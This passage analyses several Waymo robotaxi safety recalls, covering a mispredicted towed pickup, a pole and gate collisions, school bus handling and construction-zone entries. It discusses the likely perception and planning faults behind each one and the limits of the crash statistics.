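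Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the rear, and they were turned. This kept the pickup at a steady angle to the tow truck and away from the path directly behind it. Waymo calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch" in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

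Waymo does not publish the wrong forecast, but the way the pickup was being towed suggests what it could have been. Most vehicles move roughly along their own length, and most trailers swing back into line behind the vehicle that pulls them. The attached end of the pickup was ahead and to the left, so both patterns would take it left, out of the Waymo car's lane. If the pickup was moving at 10 m/s and was turned 15 degrees from the direction of the road, a forecast along its length would move it sideways at 2.6 m/s. In 1.5 s it would move 3.9 m sideways, which is more than the width of a typical lane. The pickup actually kept the same sideways position and continued to block the lane.

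This is the reverse of the side encounters in NeuroNCAP, where a rule based on present position failed because the other vehicle was not yet in the lane. That rule would probably have braked for the pickup, since part of it was already in the lane. A planner needs forecasts to handle crossing traffic, but it also needs to detect when an object keeps departing from its forecast. After one second of observation, the pickup would have been 2.6 m from the position predicted in the example.

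The pickup and the wrong-way car both have their headlights towards the ego vehicle, but the wrong-way car is approaching at 60 m/s, while the pickup was moving in the same direction as the Waymo cars. A model that inferred direction of travel from the visible end of a vehicle would take both to be oncoming. There is no sign that Waymo's system made this mistake, and a car that expected an oncoming vehicle would have had more reason to brake.

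The second collision indicates that the first was not a matter of unlucky timing. Both cars ran the same software, which Waymo then replaced across its fleet of 444 vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. (For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means an official record of a software update, not a return of cars to a workshop.)

By February 2024, Waymo had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver. The rate of two collisions in that distance mostly reflects how seldom tow trucks pull vehicles this way. The number of encounters with such vehicles would be more informative. The published record is consistent with the system failing every time, if no other Waymo car had met one, or in 1% of cases, if 200 others had passed one safely.

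### Wrongly judged objects in later recalls

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 reports of crashes or possible traffic violations. Seventeen were crashes, none with injuries. Several of Waymo's later recalls involved cars that misjudged how to respond to an object.

The clearest error of relevance involved a wooden utility pole. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit the pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision:

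- The pole stands within the road, and the map has no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gives the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole is in the car's intended path.
- No other object near the pole would make the car steer away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Such a score is useful for deciding when a car can drive through something, such as leaves or a plastic bag. The perception system must have registered the pole to score it, so detection did not fail completely. The fourth condition also means that a bin beside the pole could have prevented the collision. A test with both objects in the alley would then have passed because of the bin rather than the pole.

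Waymo's collisions with gates and chains are harder to assign to a component. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection." A chain across a driveway is thin enough for a detector to miss, but the detector could also find it and the planner treat it as harmless, and these two faults need different repairs.

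The report mentions 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Seven had happened by late April 2024, and Waymo had completed only a little over a million trips in total by that February, so the early rate was several collisions per million trips. InsideEVs quotes Waymo's figure of over 250,000 paid trips a week at the time of the recall in 2025. If Waymo had run that many for the full two years, it would have completed 26 million trips, with fewer than one collision per million. Both rates are per trip rather than per gate encountered, and they leave out gates that a car failed to detect but did not hit.

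Official records are also biased towards errors that cause damage, such as hitting a gate or braking for a billboard, which can cause a rear-end collision. They omit cases where a planner ignores a wrong-way car on the other side of a barrier without having checked for the barrier, and cases where a car passes thousands of printed vans without slowing. Videos from private owners are even more selective, because few people publish a drive on which nothing happened.

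Waymo's cars have to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm, but they are also designed not to obstruct buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on a December 2025 recall, describes how a car could stop for the bus, then drive on to get out of its way while the bus was still signalling. The car detects the bus and at first responds correctly, but then applies the rule for a bus that is trying to move to one that is keeping traffic stopped. A removal test run before the car moved off would show that the bus influenced the plan, but not that the car was about to apply the wrong rule.

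A larger recall in 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles after cars drove into construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction.

The car should have treated the cones as a group, because a row of cones marks a lane as closed. A planner that treats them only as small, separate obstacles will find plenty of gaps to steer through. PlanT 2.0 made nearly the opposite mistake in simulation when it swerved for a construction site that did not block its lane. Both errors can come from failing to work out which part of the road the cones close.

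Waymo also says that its system may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car could have identified the closed lane and still entered it to avoid something the system had rated as more dangerous. The new software improves recognition, changes the priorities and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. Because Waymo made all three changes together, a fall in the number of such events would not show which fault had caused them.
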